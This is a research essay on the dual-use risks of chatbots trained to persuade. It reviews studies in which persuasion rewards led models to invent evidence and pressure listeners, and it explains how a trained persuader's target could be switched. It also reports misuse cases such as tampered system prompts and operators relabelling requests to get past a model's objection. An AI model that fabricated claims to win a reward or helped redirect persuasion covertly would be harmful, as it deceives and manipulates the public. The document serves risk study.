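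If false claims don't make a chatbot more persuasive, a developer could forbid them with little loss of effect, as Costello and colleagues did with a model that argued against conspiracy theories. But a reward based only on attitude change doesn't discourage the model from making false claims once it runs out of persuasive true ones. The developer wouldn't notice the problem from the attitude scores, because they would keep improving.

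### Where the target is stored

A system that picks replies by predicting their effects on users can keep its goal separate from its predictive skill. Suppose a developer builds one for a depolarizing chatbot and measures attitudes on a seven-point scale. For each candidate reply, a predictor estimates the user's attitude *a* after reading it. The system scores the reply as −|*a* − *m*|, where *m* is the target attitude, and sends the reply with the highest score, which is the one predicted to bring the user closest to the target.

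For a user at point 6, candidate reply A would probably bring them down to 5, while candidate reply B would push them up to 6.5.

| Reply | Predicted attitude *a* | Score when *m* = 4 | Score when *m* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 6.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The chatbot sends A when the target *m* is the midpoint, 4. If someone changes *m* to 7, it sends B and makes the user more extreme. The predictor gives the same two estimates in both cases, so nobody has to retrain it. The expensive work of gathering thousands of conversations and learning from them how people respond can all be reused for the new goal.

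The switch is somewhat harder than the table makes it look. The talking model has to write something like reply B, which it would seldom do if instructed to argue for moderation, so the person redirecting the system would have to change those instructions too. The predictor's estimate of 6.5 for reply B also has to be right. It may be inaccurate if the predictor was trained only on conversations in which a chatbot made people more moderate, since few of those replies would have made anyone more extreme. This would be less of a problem for the reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues, which was trained on arguments on both sides of hundreds of issues.

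Existing systems contain the separate pieces. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a model trained only to predict what a listener will believe. Its reward is 1 minus the size of its error, so the reward doesn't favor any particular belief. The listeners in training were mathematical models of how people update their beliefs, so the work demonstrates the principle but doesn't show that the model can predict what voters will believe.

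A few numbers can define the training target. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a judge model labels the slant of an answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the balanced label. The reward is 4 points for a 3, 2 points for a 2 or a 4, and 1 point for a 1 or a 5. This is not persuasion training, but someone could use the same judge to reward one-sided answers by moving the 4 points from the middle label to a 1 or a 5.

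Training the talking model itself is different, because the goal becomes part of the model's parameters. If a developer rewards a model over many conversations for bringing people to point 4, the model acquires a tendency to write replies that draw people toward the middle, and it has no *m* that anyone can edit. Someone who wanted to push people to 7 could train the model again or give it new instructions, which it might not follow.

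*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar case that does not involve persuasion. The researchers gave a reward model an adjustable setting for political lean. Changing the setting immediately changed which answers scored highest. But to get a model that wrote such answers, they had to use the adjusted scores to select new training examples and fine-tune a separate model for each setting.

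How firmly training fixes the direction of persuasion depends on how varied the training is. A model that has argued only for keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level might be of little use for anything else. But a depolarizing chatbot talks to users on both sides of the midpoint. It is trained to move people at 6 down and people at 2 up, so it learns to argue both for and against the same policy. It is never trained to take someone past the middle or make a moderate extreme. If the training covers many issues and the instructions name the target each time, the model may learn to pursue whatever target the instructions name. It would then be almost as easy to redirect as the system with a separate predictor.

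### Simulated audiences

Training a model's parameters with reinforcement learning takes a great many conversations, and holding them all with paid participants is slow and expensive. Most researchers therefore use another language model as the listener.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, the audience voted, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The training is repeated imitation of winners rather than full reinforcement learning, but it similarly makes whatever pleases the audience more common.

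Training produced modest gains. In the election task, the trained models competed with their original versions for votes and won 52% to 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The largest gain was for Qwen on social media, where it reached 57.5%.

The side effects look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In one case the trained model changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80. In the election messages, the share with disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. Populist language, such as warnings about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", was already common before training and rose by a few percentage points. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.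 The one clear exception was Llama's social media posts in the variant with comments, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular.

The populist language matters particularly for depolarization because a message can win votes by making the other side look dangerous, and a reward based only on votes will favour such messages. Likewise, a developer who rewarded a chatbot for shifting people's views on a policy question could produce one that moderated their opinions but worsened their feelings, as Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot did without any training.

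In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with full reinforcement learning. They turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey into a game. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays the juror and states how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability after three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

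The untrained Qwen3-4B raised the probability of conviction by 49 percentage points against a juror who started at 10%. After 100 training steps, the model raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. The number of fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. The model put more pressure on the juror too, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

The trained model fabricated evidence in 73% of games when the juror started out undecided, and in nearly all games when the juror was sceptical. Depolarizing chatbots are meant for people with extreme opinions, who may well be harder to persuade than an undecided juror. The trained prosecutors also fabricated substantially more when Wei and colleagues tested them as estate agents and nutrition advisers, roles they had not been trained in.

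The models sometimes failed to recognize fabricated claims as false, so some of this was not lying in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether such claims were true, later versions did worse than earlier ones, and all versions did worse when asked mid-trial. The training therefore seems to have weakened both the models' grasp of the evidence and their restraint. The two problems need separate remedies, because when the researchers also trained them to recognize fabrications, the models became almost perfect at it but used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

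In this game, false claims also seem to have helped persuade the juror. Across 8,800 conversations, fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, though honest tactics such as logical argument were associated with them too. This appears to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that falsehoods are a by-product.

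The set-up may explain much of the difference. A chatbot discussing British housing policy can draw on hundreds of true facts, but the prosecutor has a short list and can add to it only by inventing evidence. If so, training for persuasion is most likely to produce lies when few facts support the position being argued. The problem would then be smaller for a chatbot defending a moderate position on a well-researched issue than for the same chatbot after someone has given it a weak case to argue.

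The other difference is the listener. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people do to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Yet the most successful instructions in the British experiments were to use novel facts. A model trained on a simulated audience may therefore learn partly to persuade language models, and invented evidence that sounds authoritative might work better on them than on people.

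Some of the skill carries over to audiences outside training. The small model in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* was trained to persuade one listener model and also became more persuasive to two others from different companies. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The advantage is real but small, and it concerns shopping. Neither El and Zou nor Wei and colleagues tested whether their models had become better at changing people's political opinions.

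Much depends on what else the developer rewards. Liu and colleagues check whether their simulated listener has become more open to the proposal, and also ask it whether the persuader understands its worries and is persuasive. They don't ask whether it feels pressured, although their formula has room for such a question. They do instruct the listener to become more resistant when someone pushes too hard, so crude pressure indirectly lowers the model's reward, but there is no penalty for pressure the listener doesn't notice.

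A reward for immediate opinion change also leaves out whether the change lasts. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a fundraising model whose reward includes a penalty when a simulated donor agrees to give and then backs out. The penalty reduced these retractions and slightly increased donations. Since many effects of depolarizing chatbots fade within weeks, their developers would have good reason to want something similar, as would propagandists.

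Wei and colleagues tried penalizing dishonest and coercive tactics directly. Telling the model which tactics to avoid, or first fine-tuning it on clean examples, had helped at first, but much of the benefit faded as persuasion training continued. Adding a penalty to the reward cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also made the gain in persuasion much smaller, with the shift in the juror's belief improving by only about 27%. The best compromise combined the penalty with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Even then, coercion was easier to remove than distortion of the facts.

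## Whether the skill carries over to other goals and topics

Rewarding a model for changing people's minds can make it more persuasive at the task it practised. The effect on dual-use risk depends on how much of this gain remains when someone gives the model a different task. If a developer trains a chatbot to soften people's views on gun control, someone else might want it to harden those views, argue about another topic such as immigration, or change people's behaviour, for example by getting them to sign a petition. The model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others.

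### The opposite side of the same issue

The cleanest comparison of opposite sides comes from the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI model condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued.

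The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). The two system prompts differed only in which side the model should take. Both told it to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. Each conversation opened with the participant's own description and typically lasted five to six minutes. The participant then rated the sentence again. The study had no untreated group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

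Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had fine-tuned not to refuse requests. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o and found similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study. One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

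In Study 1, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking shifted only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. It seems that bunking convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking convinced a smaller number to give the theory up.

The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the bunking conversations, participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. That is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what the person had just read, and someone running a real influence campaign wouldn't provide one.

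Everyone in these studies also began undecided, so the results don't show that a chatbot could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory or make a believer more certain.

GPT-4o did about equally well arguing for and against conspiracy theories, but it used more false claims when arguing for them. An AI fact-checker scored the standard model's claims at 87.0 out of 100 for accuracy when the model argued against a theory and at 67.5 when it argued for one. The share of plainly false claims was 4.5% in the first case and 22.8% in the second. The model's ability to produce a stream of relevant-sounding claims and fit them to what the person had written carried over to promoting conspiracy theories. But few true facts support most of these theories, so the model invented claims to fill the gap. On an ordinary policy question, both sides usually have plenty of true material, so a reversed chatbot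 would have less need to invent any.

A depolarizing chatbot that earned its users' trust could also leave them more open to persuasion by the same chatbot with a different goal, though nobody has tested this directly. When Costello and colleagues pooled all their experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. In Study 1, trust in AI rose after both debunking and bunking conversations, and slightly more after bunking.

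### What a midpoint chatbot practises

These experiments reversed an instruction, and it might be harder to reverse the effect of training. A midpoint chatbot learns to argue both for and against a policy, but it gets only some of the practice that a partisan persuader would need.

Walter's seven-point scale allows 42 moves from one point to another. A chatbot that only brings people toward point 4, and never past it, practises 12 of them: six upward from points 1, 2 or 3, and six downward from points 5, 6 or 7. It gets no practice at the other 30, which are the moves a partisan campaign would want most. Of these, 12 take someone further from the middle and 18 take someone across it.

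The count overstates the gap because the arguments overlap. A fact about the cost of aid to Ukraine that moves one person from 7 to 5 could move another from 4 to 2. The participants in the conspiracy experiments began near the middle of the scale, and GPT-4o moved them toward either end without any persuasion training. So a capable model can already produce the shifts that midpoint training leaves out, but these experiments don't show whether midpoint training would make it better at this.

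There is good reason to think the skill might not carry over. A model rewarded for moving everyone toward the middle could learn replies that make people on both sides less certain, such as pointing out that the evidence is mixed or that opponents have a reasonable worry. These replies would be little use for turning a moderate into an enthusiast, but they could help someone who profits from doubt, such as a company that wants the public to think the science about its product is unsettled.

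The mix of users also matters. If nine in ten of a chatbot's users started above the midpoint, nearly all its practice would be in persuading people to move down the scale, and it would in effect be a one-sided persuader. A developer could check for this by measuring the training gain separately for users who started above and below the midpoint.

### Other topics

Google DeepMind's nine studies provide the main evidence that persuasive success varies by topic. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Of these, 3,603 considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, 3,309 divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and 3,189 chose between two fictitious health supplements.

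About a third of the participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest turned over six cards whose arguments also favoured one option.

Akbulut and colleagues separate efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, compared with those who read the cards. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A salesman who constantly invents deadlines has a high propensity to manipulate, but low efficacy if nobody buys.

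People who were neutral or already leaned the model's way counted as strengthened in their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. People who leaned the other way counted as switching if they crossed the middle. The table shows the results for the model instructed to manipulate.

| Domain | Belief measure | Model | Cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
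| Public policy | Strengthened | 56% | 47% | 1.46 |
| Public policy | Switched sides | 49% | 31% | 2.10 |
| Finance | Strengthened | 49% | 17% | 4.76 |
| Finance | Switched sides | 65% | 35% | 3.44 |
| Health | Strengthened | 59% | 58% | 1.04 |
| Health | Switched sides | 55% | 46% | 1.42 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means no difference. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the model and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76.

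By this measure, the model was very effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the work, concludes that "success in one domain does not predict success in another".

The contrast looks smaller in percentages. The model strengthened the views of about half the eligible people or slightly more in every domain, while the cards' results varied more, from 17% in finance to 58% in health. The health cards were presented as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and such reviews may be persuasive in themselves. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the cards could explain part of the difference. They also found that participants thought the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than elsewhere, and suggest that its safety training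 on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the weak health result reflects safeguards more than a lack of skill.

A more basic problem with using these studies to reject a general persuasion skill is that they tested only one model. To find out whether pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at history, you need marks from several pupils. DeepMind's results are a good reason to test a model in each area where it could do harm, as the researchers themselves conclude. But the results don't show whether a model that improves in one area also improves in the others.

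*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closer to answering this because it compares several models on the same two issues. In its first experiment, with 12,988 participants, four models argued for a left-wing position, that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, and a right-wing one, that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15.

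Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive on both issues. It raised the share of people who agreed with it by 22.4 percentage points on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage. (Most of the other experiments used points on a 0–100 scale instead.) Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both, with 20.9 and 14.1. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 followed, in a different order on each issue.

With four models, the same two would finish first and second in the same order one time in twelve by chance, and some of the gaps were small. But in a second experiment, with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, the chatbots argued against whatever each participant believed, and Chen and colleagues report that the results mostly held across issues and sides. This fits a general skill reasonably well and is also compatible with DeepMind's results, since one topic can be harder than another for every model while the better persuaders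 stay ahead on both.

Particular tactics seem to carry over less well. An instruction to persuade with information, which had worked best in the British experiments, slightly helped three of the four models in the first experiment but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. So a developer who finds a tactic that works for one model can't assume it will work for another.

The evidence above compares finished models. The claim that persuasion skills gained in training transfer goes back at least to *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which reports that "persuasion ability developed in one domain is transferable to other domains". The model was trained on pairs of similar marketing tweets from the same account, one of which had received far more likes. The tests of transfer included predicting how many views a blog article would get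 and how long readers would stay on it. Another model judged the persuasive writing. The finding is relevant to advertising, but writing a popular tweet is a different task from changing someone's mind about a policy.

The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues offers better evidence, although they did not design it to test transfer. They took their training arguments from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic and the ten test issues, which included statehood for Puerto Rico and the future of the penny, from a different study. The gain from fine-tuning therefore came on issues chosen separately from the training material. Some subjects may still have overlapped, and the experiment did not include texts arguing both sides of each issue, so the two sides could not be compared.

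Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the same collection in *Emergent Persuasion* to find out whether training a model on harmless persuasion would make it start persuading people about harmful things. They removed the 280 arguments that relied on deception, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the roughly 1,000 that remained, which covered harmless topics. To test the model, they had a simulated user express doubt about each of 600 claims. They didn't tell the model to persuade the user, and an AI judge decided whether it tried to anyway.

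After training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%. Attempts to promote claims about weakening human control of AI rose from 25% to 33%, and attempts to promote plainly harmful acts rose from 0 to 4%. In one of those harmful cases, the simulated user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, and the trained model replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary. The rate for controversial political claims hardly changed, from 78% to 77%. However, the test did not count cases in which the model argued against a claim, so the model could have become more argumentative on political topics without a change in its score.

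The training seems to have changed how the model usually responds. The original model usually acknowledged both points of view, even on whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled, while the trained model picked a side. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether its responses would persuade anyone, and they tested only one small model with one set of arguments. But the result suggests that a depolarizing chatbot could pose a risk even without a malicious user. A model trained to argue for compromise on taxes might begin trying to persuade people on subjects its developer never considered.

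They also looked for persuasion in the model's internal activity. Using 36 pairs of examples, they calculated how that activity differed between responses that tried to persuade and responses that didn't, then amplified the difference. This did not reliably produce more attempts to persuade. The effect would probably have been clearer if a single internal setting controlled persuasion, but one method failing on one small model is weak evidence against such a setting.

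In simulations, at least some of the skill also carries over to new audiences. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on two listener models that weren't used in its training. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted its proposals 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 45% of the time, compared with 52% for the original listener. The trained persuader did better than the untrained ones with all three listeners. In DeepMind's studies of real people, participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and America. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the conditions for that comparison, so it shows that the populations changed their answers at different rates, but not necessarily that the model persuaded them to different degrees.

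### From opinions to actions

Someone who takes over a persuasive chatbot may care more about changing what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could influence the actions of 14,779 British adults. Ordinary commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

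The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political chat. Participants also gave slightly more money to the organizations behind the petitions.

Surprisingly, skill at persuading people to support a cause did not seem to carry over to getting them to act on it. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were no better than the rest at getting signatures (the correlation was 0.05). In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was significant. With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and any relationship was harder to detect because the effects on signing varied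 little between strategies.

Other results point the same way, though. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model mix every technique increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Where participants said they had learned a lot, opinions moved further, but signing did not increase more. The opinion effects came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

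This is fairly reassuring about one way depolarization training could lead to harm. A chatbot trained to moderate opinions would practise on people who disagree with it, and it would probably learn to use facts. Neither seems to be what gets sympathizers to act, so the training might add little to a campaign that aims to mobilize its own side. But such a campaign would hardly need the training, since even the weakest strategy had a large effect with an ordinary model.

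DeepMind's studies also found smaller effects on actions than on beliefs in most comparisons. In the policy studies, 40% of those who talked to the manipulative model agreed to sign a petition that matched its goal, compared with 34% of card readers, and the model had no significant effect on donations. In finance, 62% put bonus money into their chosen investment, compared with 52%. Costello and colleagues found a similar gap in a later experiment: arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief but barely changed what people said they would post online.

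How often the model used manipulative tactics was a poor guide to any of these outcomes. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs and getting signatures. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear when it was already failing to persuade. The AI judge that counted the tactics also agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on borderline cases. Even so, avoiding manipulative tactics doesn't show that a depolarizing chatbot would be a weak persuader if someone gave it another goal.

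### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model to change people's views in one approved direction and then measures how well it changes them in another. In most studies with human participants, researchers told an already trained model which side to take. The training studies come closer, but they don't separate an approved direction from a forbidden one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on arguments from both sides, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes a model trained and tested on claims from the same four collections. Chang and colleagues trained on harmless topics and tested on harmful ones, but they measured how often the model tried to persuade rather than whether people's views changed.

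Researchers could run such an experiment by making three versions of one open-weight model. They would reward the first for bringing people closer to the midpoint on, say, 20 policy issues. The second, the control, would train on the same conversations for the same length of time, but with the attitude scores shuffled, so that a conversation that moved someone by 15 points might carry the score of one that moved nobody. Any training on political conversations could make a model more fluent or less likely to refuse, and shuffling keeps those side effects while removing the link between a reply and its success. The third version would train to move people toward whichever side its instructions named, to show how much improvement the method can produce when nothing limits the direction.

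All three chatbots would then talk to new participants under the same instructions. In some conversations, they would aim for the midpoint on the original issues. In others, they would try to move undecided people toward one end of the scale on those issues. In a third set, they would argue one side of issues not covered in training. Researchers could add a petition to test behaviour. They would need to choose questions on which both sides are legitimate and tell participants afterwards what the chatbot had been trying to do.

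The result to look at is the share of the training gain that survives the change of goal:

transfer = (gain on the new goal) ÷ (gain on the approved goal)

Each gain is the midpoint-trained version's average effect minus the control's. Suppose the trained version moves people 9 points toward the midpoint and the control moves them 7, a gain of 2. If the trained version also moves undecided people 8 points toward one end and the control moves them 6.5, that gain is 1.5 and the transfer is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

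A value near 1 on the opposite side and on new issues would suggest that training for moderation produces a general persuader. A value near 0 would suggest that the skill is limited to its original purpose, if the estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable gain. A negative value would mean that the training had made the model worse at the new goal. If the third version also failed to improve at the new goals, the experiment would show only that the training method was weak.

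The main expense would be recruiting enough people to detect small differences. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, each test needs about 1,600 people per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Three versions and three tests of opinion would need about 14,400 people, far fewer than took part in the British experiments. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many.

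The researchers would also have to record the compliance rate, meaning how often each version argued for its assigned side. A midpoint-trained model might score badly on the new goal because it kept drifting back to compromise. That would be less safe than if the model lacked the skill, since a little more fine-tuning might stop the drifting.

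## Who could redirect a trained persuader, and what they would gain

There is no public record of anyone redirecting a chatbot trained to change minds. But people have redirected ordinary models for political ends, and those cases give some idea of who has the access and how others find out. Four kinds of actor could redirect a trained persuader: the developer or operator, a government with power over the developer, an outsider who retrains a released model, and a customer who writes the system prompt.

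### The developer or operator

A developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in minutes at almost no cost, and can retrain the model if new instructions aren't enough. The change is recorded mainly in the company's own records, and users see only the chatbot's replies, so employees are best placed to notice it.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt without permission to make Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had a review process for such changes but admitted that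 whoever made this one had bypassed it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. It has since published Grok's system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Grok was an ordinary model, and nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed any opinions. Users caught it quickly because Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction to favour one side only when the subject came up would have been much harder to spot. Publishing prompts helps expose such an instruction, but it wouldn't reveal a bias the developer had trained into the model.

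*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested roughly this subtler approach. The researchers built their own chatbot platform, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks, long enough to come to trust it, before the chatbot began arguing against some users' position on universal basic income. It did so only when it could avoid suspicion, for instance when they asked about the economy. The researchers expected people to be easy to persuade on this topic, but the hidden persuasion had little effect because suitable conversations rarely arose. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, and that regulators could control open persuasion more easily and customers might resent it.

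A depolarizing chatbot partly avoids this problem. People open it to talk about politics, so its developer doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. It would reach fewer people than a general assistant, but nearly every conversation would be an opportunity to persuade.

### A government with power over the developer

A government can get the same access through law or informal pressure, and the company bears most of the cost. In China, the clearest example, companies must register generative AI services with the internet regulator before launching them. They had registered 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). It also cites a test of nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions, in which Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of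 the time and Western models at most 3%.

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that the gap narrows on less sensitive questions, so technology and market differences can't fully explain it. But the evidence is observational, so it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes behavior a little closer to persuasion than refusing to answer. Three Chinese chatbots answered questions about the legitimacy of one-party rule by repeating the government's rhetoric word for word. These too were ordinary chatbots, and no documented case involves a government taking over one that a developer had trained to change attitudes.

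A government that wanted to redirect a depolarizing chatbot might not need to change its training. The chatbot moves people toward whatever position its developer calls moderate, and an official could insist on a different definition. The chatbot would still reduce polarization by its own measure while moving the public toward the government's view.

The demand itself would probably stay private. Outsiders noticed the Chinese models' refusals by putting the same questions to models from other countries. This comparison works well when one model answers and another refuses, but less well for questions on which honest developers would also disagree, such as where the political middle is on immigration.

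### An outsider who retrains a released model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs hardware and some skill, but no one's permission. Small models can run on a laptop. The company that released the model can't see what happens to it afterwards, so other people can notice only its output.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian covert influence network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, many of them posing as local news outlets. The security company thinks the network very likely uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 that have been modified not to refuse requests, running on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained at a round table in January 2025 that there were no very good models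 for spreading Russian news. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models.

It isn't clear that he ever did this fine-tuning. The aim was to change what a model says about Russia, not to train it on what changes readers' minds. CopyCop uses its models to write and rewrite articles.

Carelessness exposed the network. One article contained a model's apology that it couldn't visit external websites, along with its knowledge cutoff date. Dougan also let a French television crew film some of his code. Recorded Future suspects that models altered in this way follow instructions less reliably, which makes errors like the one in the article more common. A better model would presumably make fewer of them.

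Outsiders can also undo a political slant. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that one of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. When researchers put the same question to a model distilled from it, meaning one trained on its outputs, the answer was that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This finding concerns factual answers, and a persuasive habit might be harder or easier to remove. But it suggests that a developer who releases a depolarizing model can't count on other people's versions keeping its approved aim.

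### A customer with a system prompt

A customer needs only an account and enough money to pay for usage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its ordinary Claude models, which had no persuasion training. In one, an actor ran a persona called "Deadshot". The company links this actor with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A "doctrine file" gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates.

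Another case is closer to what a trained persuader would do. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The operators understood that people are more willing to listen to a friend than to a stranger. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that someone else was writing the messages. The operators also analysed some 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It is not known whether any of them changed their minds.

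Of the four actors, the customer leaves the most evidence with someone else, because the instructions pass through the provider's servers, often before the campaign has started. The provider can close the account. But it can no longer see what happens to the material once it is published elsewhere, and banned customers come back. A man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

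Customers can also reword a request to get past a model's objection. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to score his staff's articles on political criteria. When Claude objected to the criteria, he gave them neutral labels and continued. Someone misusing a depolarizing chatbot would find this easy, because its provider expects to see words such as "balance" and "common ground".

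### What a depolarization project leaves behind

A project that trains a depolarizing chatbot produces up to four things that someone else could use: the tuned model, the reward model, the conversations labelled with changes in attitude, and a channel through which the public is willing to talk. How useful each one is depends on who has it.

The tuned model is the easiest to use and would suit an outsider with little expertise. It is also the only one a customer would normally interact with. But it becomes outdated quickly, since next year's ordinary model may persuade better.

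A reward model can be reused with different language models, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with models from Meta, OpenAI and xAI. That makes it attractive to an outsider who can already run a model but has no way to measure persuasion. Their reward model ran on OpenAI's service, so a thief couldn't have copied it as a file, and OpenAI could have shut it down. A reward model built from open weights would have neither protection.

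The labelled conversations can be used to train future reward models. At about nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind this one took roughly 8,400 hours. If participants earned £10 an hour, their pay alone would come to £84,000. An ambitious state-linked operation could afford that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes plans by a user linked to the Russian network Rybar for campaigns in Africa, the largest with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. A leaked data set would be worth far more to the man in Bangladesh than to such an operation, if he knew how to use it.

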